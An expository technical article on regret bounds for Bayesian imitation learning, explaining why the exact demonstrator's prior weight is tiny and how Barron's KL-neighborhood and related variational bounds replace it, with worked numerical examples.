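# Bayesian imitation bounds from prior mass near the demonstrator

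## Why does the exact demonstrator get almost no prior weight?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the imitator, learns to act by observing a demonstrator, typically a person such as a driver or a clerk who answers customers' email. The imitator sees what the demonstrator did in each situation and tries to choose the same actions with the same probabilities. A Bayesian imitator starts with a large collection of candidate descriptions of the demonstrator and gives each one a weight before any data arrive. It predicts with the weighted average of the candidates' predictions, and as it gets more data, it shifts weight toward the candidates that predict well.

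Much of the method's theoretical support comes from a short theorem. It caps the imitator's total prediction error, over a sequence of any length, at a number that depends only on the prior weight of the candidate that describes the demonstrator exactly. For a human demonstrator, that weight is zero or vanishingly small, so the cap is infinite or too large to be useful. A modified theorem, which builds directly on the original proof, also counts the weight of candidates that are close to the demonstrator.

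### Policies, histories and log loss

At each step the demonstrator takes an action and the environment returns an observation. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each action after each history, and the environment is the corresponding rule for observations. For example, a policy might pick A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 regardless of the history, or repeat the last action with probability 0.9. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, let both rules depend on the entire history, so a policy can describe a person who learns on the job or gets tired in the afternoon. π* is the demonstrator's policy.

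The usual score for a probabilistic prediction is the log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the action that then occurred. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Take a demonstrator who picks A with probability 0.3. A predictor that knows her policy loses 1.20 nats whenever she picks A and 0.36 whenever she picks B, which averages to 0.61. No predictor can do better on average, because her choices are random. A predictor that gives each action probability 0.5 loses 0.69 every time. The gap of about 0.08 nats per action is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from her distribution p to the predictor's distribution q:

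KL(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric. Under the standard conventions, restated in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026), an action that the demonstrator never takes adds nothing to the sum. But if the predictor gives probability zero to an action she takes even occasionally, the divergence is infinite.

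### The Bayes mixture and its error bound

The prior, W, is the imitator's probability distribution over candidate policies before it has seen any demonstration, and w(π) is the weight it puts on policy π. Suppose the imitator considers three policies, which pick A with fixed probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 and have prior weights 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Its first prediction for A is the weighted average, 0.60. The demonstrator then picks B. Bayes' rule multiplies each policy's weight by the probability the policy gave to B, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The posterior weights are 0.175, 0.75 and 0.075, and the next prediction for A is 0.495. An imitator that predicts this way is a Bayes mixture, written ξ.

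If the demonstrator picks B and then A, the mixture has given that sequence probability 0.40 × 0.495 = 0.198. Averaging the candidates' probabilities for the whole sequence (0.21, 0.25 and 0.09) with the original prior weights also gives 0.198. The two calculations always agree because rescaling the weights after each action divides them by the probability the mixture gave that action, which cancels in the product.

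Observations do not disturb this. Let hₜ be the history before step t, and let P(h | π) be the probability of a whole history h of T steps when policy π chooses the actions in an environment μ:

P(h | π) = Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · μ(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

The μ factors are the same whichever policy acts, so the probability of the history under the mixture is still the prior-weighted average over candidates. One term of that average belongs to the demonstrator's own policy. The other terms are zero or positive, and dropping them can only make the total smaller:

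P(h | ξ) = Σ w(π) P(h | π) ≥ w(π*) P(h | π*)

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls this property dominance and treats it as the most important one the mixture has. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives, for every history the demonstrator can produce,

ln [P(h | π*) / P(h | ξ)] ≤ ln [1 / w(π*)]

An inequality that holds for every history also holds on average. The average of the left side over the demonstrator's histories is the imitator's regret, meaning its expected total log loss minus the demonstrator's own. Hence

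regret ≤ ln [1 / w(π*)]

and T appears nowhere on the right. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) traces the result to Ray Solomonoff's work of 1978 and Hutter's book of 2005.

In the three-policy example, the bound is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, however long the run. At most 23 steps can have an expected divergence above 0.1 nats, since 24 would exceed the total. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, point out that regret is also the expected extra length of a compressed file when the compressor uses the mixture in place of the unknown true source. On that reading, ln(1/w(π*)) is the length in nats of the code that identifies the demonstrator, where policies with higher prior weight get shorter codes.

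The cancellation of μ also splits regret into steps. In the ratio P(h | π*) / P(h | ξ) only the action probabilities survive, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum. Averaging over the demonstrator's histories gives

regret = Σₜ E [ KL(π*(· | hₜ) ‖ ξ(· | hₜ)) ]

By the chain rule for KL divergence, regret is the sum of one-step divergences between action distributions, each averaged over the histories that the demonstrator produces. An imitator of drivers can therefore satisfy the bound with a poor model of traffic, because it never has to predict traffic. The same is true of ordinary behavior cloning, where the learner fits a single policy to the recorded actions. As *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) notes, the policy doesn't affect the environment's transition probabilities, so the policy with the lowest log loss on actions also makes the recorded trajectories most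 likely.

The bound applies to an imitator that predicts while the demonstrator acts. An imitator that acts alone can reach histories she would never have produced, and the expectation above does not bound its errors on those histories.

### A continuous prior gives every single policy weight zero

The bound depends on the logarithm of the demonstrator's prior weight, so a weight of one in a million adds 13.8 nats and one in a trillion adds 27.6. A small weight is therefore tolerable unless it is astronomically small. But a weight of zero makes the bound infinite, and a continuous prior, the most common kind in statistics, assigns zero weight to any exact demonstrator.

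The demonstrator in the earlier example picks A with probability 0.3. If the imitator knows only that she picks A at some fixed rate θ between 0 and 1, the natural prior over θ is uniform. This prior gives the interval from 0.2 to 0.4 a weight of 0.2, the interval from 0.29 to 0.31 a weight of 0.02, and the single point 0.3 a weight of 0. The theorem still holds for this imitator, but its bound is ln(1/0), which is infinite and therefore uninformative.

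The imitator still predicts well. With a uniform prior, the mixture reduces to Laplace's rule: after n actions, k of them A, it gives A probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the demonstrator has picked A 30 times in 100, the next prediction is 31/102, or 0.304. The regret is easy to calculate because the mixture makes every count of A's from 0 to n equally likely in advance. For a rate of 0.3, it is about 1.7 nats after 100 actions, 2.8 after 1,000 and 4.0 after 10,000. Lattimore and Hutter prove the general version under mild smoothness conditions: for a family of policies with d continuous parameters, regret grows no faster than (d/2) ln n plus a constant. That constant contains the prior's density at the true parameter, where the old bound had the exact demonstrator's weight. So the imitator predicts almost perfectly even though the exact-weight theorem gives no useful bound. The theorem's proof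 drops every candidate except the exact demonstrator, and here the dropped candidates hold all the prior weight.

Data cannot raise a prior probability of zero, because Bayes' rule updates the prior by multiplying it. Hutter makes this point with black ravens, and it also applies to a demonstrator who always picks A. If the prior on the rate of picking A is uniform, then after 500 A's in a row the posterior puts more than 99 percent of its mass on rates of at least 0.99. But the posterior probability that the rate is exactly 1 is still zero, and it remains zero however many more A's follow.

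Hutter sees two solutions. One is to replace exact hypotheses with soft ones of the form "the rate is at least 1 − ε". He considers this not unreasonable but unattractive. The other, which he prefers, is to put lumps of prior weight on special values such as 0, 1/2 and 1. He is concerned with confirming scientific laws, where people want to conclude that all ravens are black. An imitator only needs to pick A about as often as the demonstrator does, so the soft hypothesis is good enough, and the imitator doesn't have to conclude that the rate is exactly 0.3.

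Lumps of prior weight also help the exact-weight bound only if the demonstrator's rate is exactly on one of them. If the prior puts equal weight on the 99 rates 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, a demonstrator at 0.3 has weight 1/99 and a bound of 4.6 nats. A demonstrator at 0.3017 has weight zero, so her bound is infinite. Yet the candidate at 0.30 would imitate her with a divergence of about seven millionths of a nat per action, and its expected extra loss would take roughly 145,000 actions to reach one nat.

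### A program-length prior gives a human an astronomically small weight

Hutter's preferred prior extends the idea of special values to every policy that a computer program can express. It gives each policy a weight of 2 to the minus K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The programs form a prefix-free code (none is the beginning of another), which keeps the sum of the weights at or below one. For example, a policy whose shortest program is 20 bits long gets a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the probability of producing that program by flipping a coin for each bit. Simple policies get more weight than complicated ones, no computable policy gets zero, and the bound on regret becomes K ln 2. Cohen and colleagues give a similar prior as an example for imitation, optionally restricted to programs that run in linear time.

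For a demonstrator with a fixed rate of 0.3, this works but gives a weak bound. If her program takes 200 bits, the bound is 139 nats. Laplace's rule gives her zero prior weight, yet its regret would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ actions to grow that large.

The program for a human is long. Nobody knows how long, but there are estimates of parts of it. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated that an average English-speaking adult has learned 12.5 million bits of information about the language. This was their best guess, with a range from 0.8 to 41 million. It covers phonemes, word forms, word meanings, word frequencies and syntax, but nearly all of it is word meanings. They also cite Thomas Landauer's older estimate, based on performance on memory tasks, that the functional capacity of human memory is on the order of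 a billion bits. These figures give only a rough scale for the program's length, because a program for a person's policy would also need whatever does the thinking, and some of the stored information might compress.

At 12.5 million bits, the demonstrator's prior weight is a decimal point followed by more than 3.7 million zeros, and the bound on total regret is about 8.7 million nats. To guarantee an average of at most 0.01 nats per action, the imitator would need about 870 million demonstrated actions, which would take 27 years at one action per second without a break. With Landauer's figure, it would take about 2,200 years. When the demonstrator has two possible actions, a predictor that always gives each a probability of one half has a divergence of at most ln 2 per action. The exact-weight bound improves on that only after 12.5 million actions.

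Hutter argues that switching to another prior that a short program can compute would not help much, because its bound for any given policy is no better, up to an additive constant, than the one from program length. The argument does not rule out a prior that takes many bits to describe because it already contains a great deal of information about people. Cohen and colleagues suggest one way to get such a prior: let the demonstrator act for N steps, then use the posterior as the new prior. If half the candidates confidently predict one action and half another, a single step nearly doubles the weight of the true policy. They add that this fails when most candidates behave very similarly over those N steps. Near-copies of the demonstrator do behave that similarly, so a prior that includes many good approximations will be slow to concentrate on the exact policy, even though any of the approximations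 would be good enough.

All of this assumes that some program on the list matches the human exactly, giving the right probability for every action after every history that can arise. A program that gives an action probability 0.2999 when the human's probability is 0.3 does not match, even if the difference occurs only in one situation that the human meets once a year. Restricting the list to linear-time programs removes more candidates, as does any other limit that makes the imitator computable in practice. If no listed program matches, the human's exact policy has zero prior weight and the bound is infinite, as with the uniform prior.

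### How one imitation theorem depends on the exact weight

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's paper is the most direct attempt to derive a guarantee from Bayesian prediction for imitators that act in environments that never reset. Its first formal assumption, which learning theorists call realizability, is that π* belongs to the imitator's finite or countable class of candidates, each of which has positive prior weight.

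The demonstrator's prior weight, w(π*), limits how large the imitator's threshold α can usefully be. At each step the imitator ranks the candidate policies by posterior weight and keeps those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of everything ranked as high or higher. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept candidate assigns to it. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator lets the demonstrator decide. The scheme protects against bad imitation only while the demonstrator's true policy is among the kept candidates. Cohen and colleagues prove that it stays there at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w(π*). This bound is 99.9 percent if α is a thousandth of the demonstrator's prior weight, but it guarantees nothing if α is larger than that weight.

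Whoever builds the imitator has to set α below w(π*) without knowing π*, and the paper advises setting it a few orders of magnitude below. If w(π*) is zero, no positive α is low enough. Cohen and colleagues say they have no general guidance on how to estimate the weight, since it depends entirely on the prior. Setting α extremely low to be safe makes the imitator keep more candidates, find more disagreement among them and ask for help more often.

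The worked example shows how much the theorems depend on the assumption. The demonstrator, a travel agency employee, picks four yes-or-no restaurant features for each of three fussy clients, such as whether it should have a Michelin star or plenty of vegetarian dishes. Every candidate policy consists of twelve probabilities, each equal to 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 531,441 candidates. The demonstrator is one of them by construction. If the prior is even, her weight is about two in a million, the classical bound is 13.2 nats, and the example's α of 10⁻¹⁴ is comfortably low. In 20 runs of about 33,000 steps, the imitator asked for help roughly 490 times per run and no client quit. But an employee who wanted a Michelin star 70 percent of the time, instead of two thirds, would have had no prior weight, and the theorems would not have applied to her.

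The paper lists this requirement, realizability, among its main weaknesses. It says that realizability is infeasible in many real settings because any computational model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. It suggests that approximate realizability, where some candidate is within a small distance ε of the demonstrator, would likely yield interesting results, but leaves it out of scope. Much of the non-Bayesian theory makes the same assumption. For example, the main guarantees in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) are for an expert inside a finite policy class, and the other cases are in an appendix.

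Michael Cohen announced the work in a 2021 AI Alignment Forum post titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the prior probability of the correct demonstrator is probably below 2 to the minus 10¹⁴. That is a guess, far more pessimistic than either memory estimate. Even the negative logarithm of such a probability is about 7 × 10¹³ nats. Christiano thought conditioning on relevant facts about the demonstrator would help, but would still leave the probability of the truth quite low. He wrote that the approach needed a future result with a tighter bound "than just p(truth)", and he suspected that finding one would also mean giving up realizability.

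## What bound holds when only nearby policies have prior weight?

In 1988, the statistician Andrew Barron proved a bound of the kind Christiano later asked for. It replaces the prior weight of the exact demonstrator with the combined prior weight of all policies close to the demonstrator, and adds a small term for each step to account for the slight error in those policies. The bound covers only prediction error. It does not extend the ask-for-help guarantee of Cohen and colleagues to this case, because the proof of that guarantee tracks the posterior weight of the exact policy.

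### Which policies count as nearby

The sum of one-step divergences that gives the imitator's regret can also measure how far any single policy π is from the demonstrator over T actions:

KL_T(π* ‖ π) = Σₜ E [ KL(π*(· | hₜ) ‖ π(· | hₜ)) ]

Dividing by T gives the per-step divergence. The KL neighborhood B_ε of radius ε contains every policy whose per-step divergence from the demonstrator is at most ε. Its prior mass, W(B_ε), is the total prior probability of those policies.

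Small errors in a policy's probabilities add little to its divergence. The program that is off by 0.0001 in a situation that arises once a year adds about 24 billionths of a nat each time. A policy can behave absurdly in situations the demonstrator never encounters and still have zero divergence. But a policy that assigns zero probability to an action she sometimes takes has infinite divergence, so it lies outside every neighborhood, however large the radius.

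### The proof

The exact-weight theorem came from dropping every term of the mixture except the demonstrator's own. The new proof drops only the policies outside the neighborhood. Suppose that B_ε has positive prior mass. An integral replaces the sum over candidates, since the prior may be continuous, and for every history h

P(h | ξ) = ∫ P(h | π) dW(π) ≥ ∫ over B_ε of P(h | π) dW(π)

The right side is the prior mass of the neighborhood times the average probability that its members give to h. Call that average P_B(h), where each member counts in proportion to its prior weight. Then

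P(h | ξ) ≥ W(B_ε) · P_B(h)

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

ln [P(h | π*) / P(h | ξ)] ≤ −ln W(B_ε) + ln [P(h | π*) / P_B(h)]

Now average both sides over the demonstrator's histories. The left side becomes the regret. The last term becomes the KL divergence from her distribution over whole histories to the neighborhood's average distribution:

regret ≤ −ln W(B_ε) + KL(P(· | π*) ‖ P_B)

What remains is to bound that divergence, and here the proof uses convexity. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the divergence to an average of several distributions is at most the average of the divergences to each. For example, take a demonstrator with rate 0.3 and two candidates with rates 0.25 and 0.35. Their divergences from her average about 0.006 nats for a single action, but the average of the two candidates is exactly 0.3, at a divergence of zero. Every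 member of B_ε has a total divergence of at most Tε, so the average of the members does too. Hence

regret ≤ −ln W(B_ε) + Tε

Dividing by T bounds the average regret per action by ε plus a term that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. If the demonstrator has positive prior weight, setting ε to zero gives a slightly stronger version of the exact-weight theorem, because B₀ also contains every policy that agrees with her on all the histories she produces.

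The proof doesn't require the actions to be independent. The demonstrator can learn, tire or change her mind, and the environment can respond to what she does. She also doesn't have to be one of the candidates, as long as some of them are near her. Independence only simplifies the calculation. If every action is a fresh draw from the same distribution, the total divergence is T times the divergence for one action, and the neighborhood is the same set for every T. Otherwise the neighborhood can change with T, since a policy may match the demonstrator for the first thousand actions and then behave differently.

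The bound is now finite for the demonstrator who picks A with probability 0.3. Near 0.3, the divergence of a candidate with rate q is about (q − 0.3)²/0.42, so a radius of 0.01 covers rates within about 0.065 of hers. The uniform prior gives those rates a mass of about 0.13. After 100 actions, the bound is about 3.0 nats, with 2.04 from the prior mass (−ln 0.13) and 1 from the divergence (100 × 0.01). The true regret is about 1.7 nats.

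### Two sharper forms

A neighborhood has a hard edge. A policy at a per-step divergence of 0.0099 counts in full and one at 0.0101 counts for nothing, and the term Tε treats every member as if it sat on the boundary. A sharper bound lets a policy's contribution fall off smoothly with its total divergence:

regret ≤ −ln ∫ exp(−KL_T(π* ‖ π)) dW(π)

Haussler and Opper (1996), in *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions*, derive this form in a few lines. Let u(h, π) = ln [P(h | π) / P(h | π*)]. Then regret is exactly the average, over the demonstrator's histories, of

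−ln ∫ exp(u(h, π)) dW(π)

The function ln ∫ exp(u) dW is convex in u, so by Jensen's inequality, moving the average over histories inside the exponential can only raise the whole expression. The average of u over the demonstrator's histories is −KL_T(π* ‖ π). Haussler and Opper assume independent observations, but use this only in their last line, where they turn the total divergence into a multiple of the divergence for one observation.

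Inside B_ε the exponential is at least exp(−Tε), so the whole integral is at least W(B_ε) exp(−Tε), which gives the neighborhood bound. Zhang (2006), in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, proves the bound this way in one line.

| Demonstrated actions | True regret | Neighborhood bound, ε = 0.01 | Exponential bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 12.0 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 102.0 | 4.5 |

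The table gives all three quantities in nats for the demonstrator with rate 0.3 under the uniform prior. With a fixed radius, the per-step term soon dominates the bound, so the radius has to shrink as T grows. The exponential form needs no radius and stays about half a nat above the true regret.

The other sharp form is an optimization over probability distributions Q on the space of policies:

regret ≤ inf over Q of { KL(Q ‖ W) + average of KL_T(π* ‖ π) when π is drawn from Q }

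Q is a device for the analysis, and the imitator never uses it. The term KL(Q ‖ W) is the cost of concentrating on some policies more than the prior does. The second term is the cost of those policies' errors. Zhang shows that the best possible total is equal to the exponential bound, so the two forms are the same number. To see why, let Z be the integral in the exponential form, and let Q* be the distribution that reweights the prior by exp(−KL_T(π* ‖ π))/Z. For any Q with a finite total, a little algebra gives

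KL(Q ‖ W) + average of KL_T = −ln Z + KL(Q ‖ Q*)

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when Q is Q*.

Each earlier bound corresponds to a choice of Q. If Q puts all its weight on the exact demonstrator, the total is ln(1/w(π*)), the textbook bound. If Q is the prior restricted to B_ε and rescaled to sum to one, then KL(Q ‖ W) is −ln W(B_ε) and the average divergence is at most Tε, which gives the neighborhood bound. In the running example with T = 100, the best Q has a density proportional to θ³⁰(1 − θ)⁷⁰, which is the imitator's posterior after seeing 30 A's in 100 actions. For this Q, KL(Q ‖ W) is about 1.7 nats and the average divergence is about 0.5, which add up to the 2.2 in the table.

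### Where the bound comes from

Barron's lemma concerns Bayesian estimation in general. Li, Datta and colleagues (2019) restate it in *Joint Mean-Covariance Estimation via the Horseshoe*: the divergence between the true distribution of n observations and the Bayes mixture, divided by n, is at most ε − (1/n) ln W(B_ε). They also require that the neighborhood's prior mass, W(B_ε), not shrink exponentially fast as n grows. The inequality holds without this condition, as the proof above shows, but the condition drives the average error to zero. If the mass shrank exponentially, the term −(1/n) ln W(B_ε) would not go to zero.

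Li and colleagues use the lemma to choose a prior. They want to predict the activity of many genes from many genetic markers, and they expect most of the coefficients linking the two to be zero. The horseshoe prior has infinite density at zero, where an ordinary prior's density is bounded, so it puts more mass near a truth that consists mostly of zeros. In one of their simulated settings, with 100 observations, 200 predictors and 25 responses, their formula gives each zero coefficient a contribution to the total bound of about 8.1 nats under an ordinary prior and 6.0 under the horseshoe, ignoring constant factors. The exact-weight theorem cannot be used to compare them because both priors give the exact truth zero weight.

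In 1991 Barron and Thomas Cover introduced a related quantity, the index of resolvability, for data compression. Suppose that a sender describes data in two parts: first a distribution chosen from a list, then the data in a code suited to that distribution. A distribution close to the truth may need a long description, and a simple one may fit the data badly. For n independent observations from a true distribution p, the index is the best compromise per observation:

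minimum over k of { KL(p ‖ p_k) + (1/n) ln(1/w_k) }

where w_k is the weight of the k-th distribution on the list. In terms of policies, this is the variational bound with all of Q's weight on a single candidate.

The bound is finite for the demonstrator whose rate of 0.3017 falls between two of the 99 rates on the imitator's list. Using the candidate rate of 0.30, the regret after T actions is at most 4.6 nats plus 0.000007 T, which is still below 4.7 nats after 10,000 actions.

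The same calculation can help with a human demonstrator if a much shorter program comes close to her policy. If a million-bit program came within 0.005 nats per action, about 139 million actions would be enough to guarantee an average of 0.01 nats, instead of the 870 million that the exact-weight bound needed. Nobody has exhibited such a program, so the example shows only how much a good approximation would reduce the number of actions needed.

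*The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling* (Barron, Rissanen and Yu, 1998) gives the version for Bayes mixtures. It replaces the single candidate with a set of candidates and optimizes over sets, and the best sets are KL neighborhoods. The resulting index bounds both the extra code length per observation and the Bayes mixture's time-averaged KL prediction error, which is regret divided by T.

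Other results use the index to show that the single distribution the method selects is close to the truth. Barron and Cover proved this for independent observations, under a stricter condition on the code lengths. *Finite-sample risk bounds for maximum likelihood estimation with arbitrary penalties* (Brinda and Klusowski, 2017) shows that this kind of guarantee does not need independence either. To be useful, its general inequality only requires the truth to have a finite divergence to some candidate. The paper also notes that, for smooth families with independent data, resolvability bounds the error of the selected distribution by a multiple of (ln n)/n, which is weaker than the best possible rate of 1/n. The logarithm is not a weakness for regret, because regret adds up the errors of all the steps. With d parameters to learn, an error of about d/(2t) at step t sums to roughly (d/2) ln T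 over T steps.

### A perfect imitator with no nearby policies

The neighborhood bound shows that prior mass near the demonstrator is enough for good imitation, but a simple example proves that it isn't necessary.

Suppose the demonstrator flips a fair coin at every step and picks A for heads and B for tails. Each candidate policy deterministically follows one fixed infinite sequence of A's and B's. The prior is uniform over these sequences, so each of the 2ᵀ openings of length T has the same mass. At every step, each candidate gives probability zero to an action that the demonstrator takes half the time, so every candidate is infinitely far from her. All of her neighborhoods are therefore empty, and the neighborhood, exponential and variational bounds are all infinite.

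Yet the mixture gives every opening of length T probability 2⁻ᵀ, as the coin does. At every step, half of the candidates that agree with the actions so far continue with A, so the imitator gives A probability one half and its regret is zero.

The example also works with finite divergences. If each candidate gives its preferred letter a probability of 0.9 and the other letter 0.1, every candidate has a divergence of 0.51 nats per action, and after 100 actions even the sharper bounds are 51 nats. At each step, half of the prior still favors each letter regardless of the earlier actions, so the mixture still gives each letter a probability of one half and the regret is still zero.

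The slack comes entirely from the convexity step. The proof replaces the divergence to the average policy with the average of the divergences, and in this example the candidates' errors cancel when the mixture averages them. The line before that step holds for any set of policies with positive prior mass, near or far:

regret ≤ −ln(prior mass of the set) + KL(demonstrator ‖ average of the set)

If the set is the whole prior, this is an equality. A group of policies can therefore imitate well together even if each one imitates badly.

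The example also shows that the prior mass near the demonstrator depends on the list of candidates used to describe the imitator. A prior with all its weight on the fair-coin policy leads to exactly the same predictions as the uniform prior over sequences, but it gives the demonstrator weight one, so the textbook bound is zero. Regret is the same under both descriptions because it depends only on the mixture's predictions. So if a measurement finds almost no prior mass near a demonstrator, this bound gives no useful guarantee, but the imitator may still do well.

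### When prior mass does determine regret

The fair-coin demonstrator is unusual in one respect: she could not have come from the prior, which contains only deterministic policies. For demonstrators who do come from the prior, Haussler and Opper prove a lower bound to go with the upper one. It uses the overlap between two policies, the sum over all histories of √(P(h | π*) P(h | π)). The overlap is 1 when the policies produce the same histories with the same probabilities, and 0 when they never produce the same history. One case of their theorem can be written as

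average of −ln ∫ overlap(π*, π) dW(π) ≤ average regret ≤ average of −ln ∫ exp(−KL_T(π* ‖ π)) dW(π)

where all three averages are over demonstrators drawn from the prior. Both ends measure how much of the prior lies close to a typical demonstrator, with different notions of closeness. Haussler and Opper state the theorem for independent observations, but it covers a single observation too. If that one observation is the whole history of T steps, the steps can depend on one another in any way.

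For smooth families, the gap between the lower and upper bounds on regret approaches only about 0.69 nats per parameter as T grows. For the rate-0.3 demonstrator after 100 actions, the bounds are about 1.5 and 2.2 nats, and the true regret is 1.7 nats.

One of Haussler and Opper's examples, adapted here to imitation, tests the connection between mass and regret in a less familiar case. Suppose a clerk takes a minimum time θ to answer any email, plus a random delay drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute. A candidate whose minimum is even slightly too high rules out some of her answers, so its divergence is infinite. A candidate whose minimum is x minutes too low has a divergence of exactly x. Her neighborhood therefore includes no candidates with a minimum above θ, and its mass shrinks in proportion to the radius ε. For the rate of picking A, the mass shrinks more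 slowly, in proportion to √ε. Regret differs correspondingly, growing like ln T for the clerk and like half of ln T for the coin-like demonstrator.

The lower bound holds for most individual demonstrators as well as on average. Haussler and Opper show that, for any δ, the demonstrators whose regret is more than δ nats below their own lower value have total prior probability at most e^(−δ). With δ = 5, that is less than 0.7 percent. The fair-coin demonstrator is one of these exceptions. Her overlap with each deterministic candidate is 2^(−T/2), which would put her lower value at about 35 nats after 100 actions, but her true regret is zero. If the demonstrator is instead one of the deterministic sequences, the mixture gives each new action probability 1/2. Her regret is then T ln 2, or about 69 nats after 100 actions, and the theorem's lower and upper bounds both equal exactly T ln 2.

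Chen, Guntuboyina and Zhang (2014), in *On Bayes risk lower bounds*, use prior mass and regret to limit how accurately the demonstrator's policy can be estimated from the data. Suppose that the demonstrator is drawn from the prior, and let I be the average regret in nats, which equals the information that the data carry about her policy. If no ball of radius t has prior mass above e^(−2I)/4, every estimate has an average error of at least t/2. Under the uniform prior over rates, a ball of radius 0.01 has a mass of at most 0.02. Any method whose average error is below 0.005 therefore needs enough data for the average regret to exceed 1.26 nats. The average regret actually needed is about 3.7 nats, so the bound is loose, but it requires only the masses of small balls.

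None of these lower bounds applies directly to a human demonstrator, because people are not drawn at random from a prior over programs or neural networks, and a person may be exceptional under such a prior, as the coin is. The upper bounds still apply because they hold for each demonstrator separately.

### Countable mixtures for any set of demonstrators

Haussler and Opper take the prior as given. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, considers how well the best prior can do, measured by long-run average regret. The results hold for any set of possible demonstrators, even an uncountable one with no parameters or other structure. Some Bayes mixture of countably many members of the set achieves the lowest worst-case average regret that any predictor, Bayesian or not, can achieve. Also, for any predictor, some such mixture does at least as well in the long run on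 every member of the set.

A countable prior can do this even though it gives weight zero to almost every member of an uncountable set. Ryabko's example is the set of all deterministic binary sequences in which the long-run share of 1's is one third. A predictor that gives 1 a probability of one third at every step loses about 0.64 nats per symbol on each of them, and no predictor has a better worst case. A prior over deterministic candidates can match it. For a given length n, roughly e^(0.64n) openings have a share of 1's close to one third. The prior includes one full sequence from the set for each of these openings and divides weight equally among them. The construction is repeated for longer and longer openings and stricter tolerances, with the total weight of each round decreasing slowly. Whatever sequence the demonstrator follows, at each length some candidate has agreed with her so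 far, and its prior weight is large enough to keep the loss to about 0.64 nats per symbol.

Those stand-ins have zero divergence from the demonstrator over the first n symbols, so they lie in her neighborhood for that stretch, though they may differ from her at the next symbol. Ryabko's general proof requires only that, for each history a demonstrator is likely to produce, some candidate with enough weight gives that history a high enough probability. Different histories can rely on different candidates. The deterministic candidates meet this condition for the fair coin because each predicts one of her possible histories, although none matches her policy as a whole.

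The theorem is weaker in practice than the neighborhood bound. It concerns only the limiting average loss per step, where any regret that grows more slowly than T averages out to zero, so the result is the same whether the total regret is 2 nats or 9 million. For some sets, including the one in the example, the best worst-case average is well above zero, so even an optimal imitator keeps making errors at a constant rate. The theorem also proves that a good prior exists but gives no practical way to find one.

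Ryabko's result also requires the demonstrator to belong to the set, though she may have no prior weight of her own. He contrasts it with his earlier result for data from outside the set. There is an uncountable set of policies for which some predictor does as well in the long run as the best member, whatever the source of the data. But every Bayes mixture over that set does worse than the best member by a fixed amount per step on some source. By the neighborhood bound, this can happen only if the near-best policies for that source have exponentially small prior mass. Ryabko advises enlarging the set until it includes the true source, even if this raises the worst-case loss.

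## How small should the neighborhood be for a given number of demonstrations?

The neighborhood bound, −ln W(B_ε) + Tε, holds for every radius ε, so we can choose ε freely. A smaller radius lowers the second term but raises the first, because the neighborhood contains fewer policies.

The neighborhood's radius is used only in the proof and doesn't affect the Bayes mixture's predictions. The mixture's regret therefore satisfies the bound at every radius, and the imitator doesn't need to choose one or know the number of demonstrations, T, in advance. The tightness of the best bound depends on how quickly the neighborhood loses prior mass as it shrinks.

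### Policies with a fixed number of parameters

Suppose that d numbers, written together as θ, specify each candidate policy, and that the demonstrator's own policy has the value θ*. The per-step divergence is zero at θ* and cannot go below zero, so its slope there is zero too. Close to θ*, it normally grows with the square of the distance:

per-step divergence ≈ ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ J (θ − θ*)

The matrix J is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the policy's behavior changes with θ. For a demonstrator who picks A at rate 0.3, J is the single number 1/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.76.

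The policies within radius ε therefore fill an ellipsoid. Its width in each direction is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). If the prior density hardly varies across the ellipsoid, the prior mass scales the same way, and the bound becomes

(d/2) ln(1/ε) + Tε + constant

The derivative of the bound with respect to ε is T − d/(2ε), which is zero at ε = d/(2T). At that radius, the members' errors contribute d/2 nats in total, and the whole bound is (d/2) ln T plus a constant.

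| Demonstrated actions | Best radius | Rates inside | Prior mass | Bound | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.256 to 0.347 | 0.091 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.286 to 0.315 | 0.029 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.295 to 0.305 | 0.009 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

The table gives the results in nats for the rate-0.3 demonstrator under the uniform prior. With 10,000 actions, the bound is 102 nats at the fixed radius of 0.01 and 5.2 nats at the best radius. The radius doesn't need to be precise, since doubling or halving the best one adds at most 0.15 nats per parameter to the bound, but a radius ten times too large adds about 3.3 nats per parameter.

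*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (Hutter, 2003) explains the logarithm by counting digits. T actions are too few to distinguish two rates that differ by much less than 1/√T, so a binary fraction with about ½ log₂ T digits is as good as the true rate. Each digit contributes ln 2 nats, for a total of ½ ln T. For 10,000 actions, that is 6.6 binary digits, or 4.6 nats.

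### The constant term

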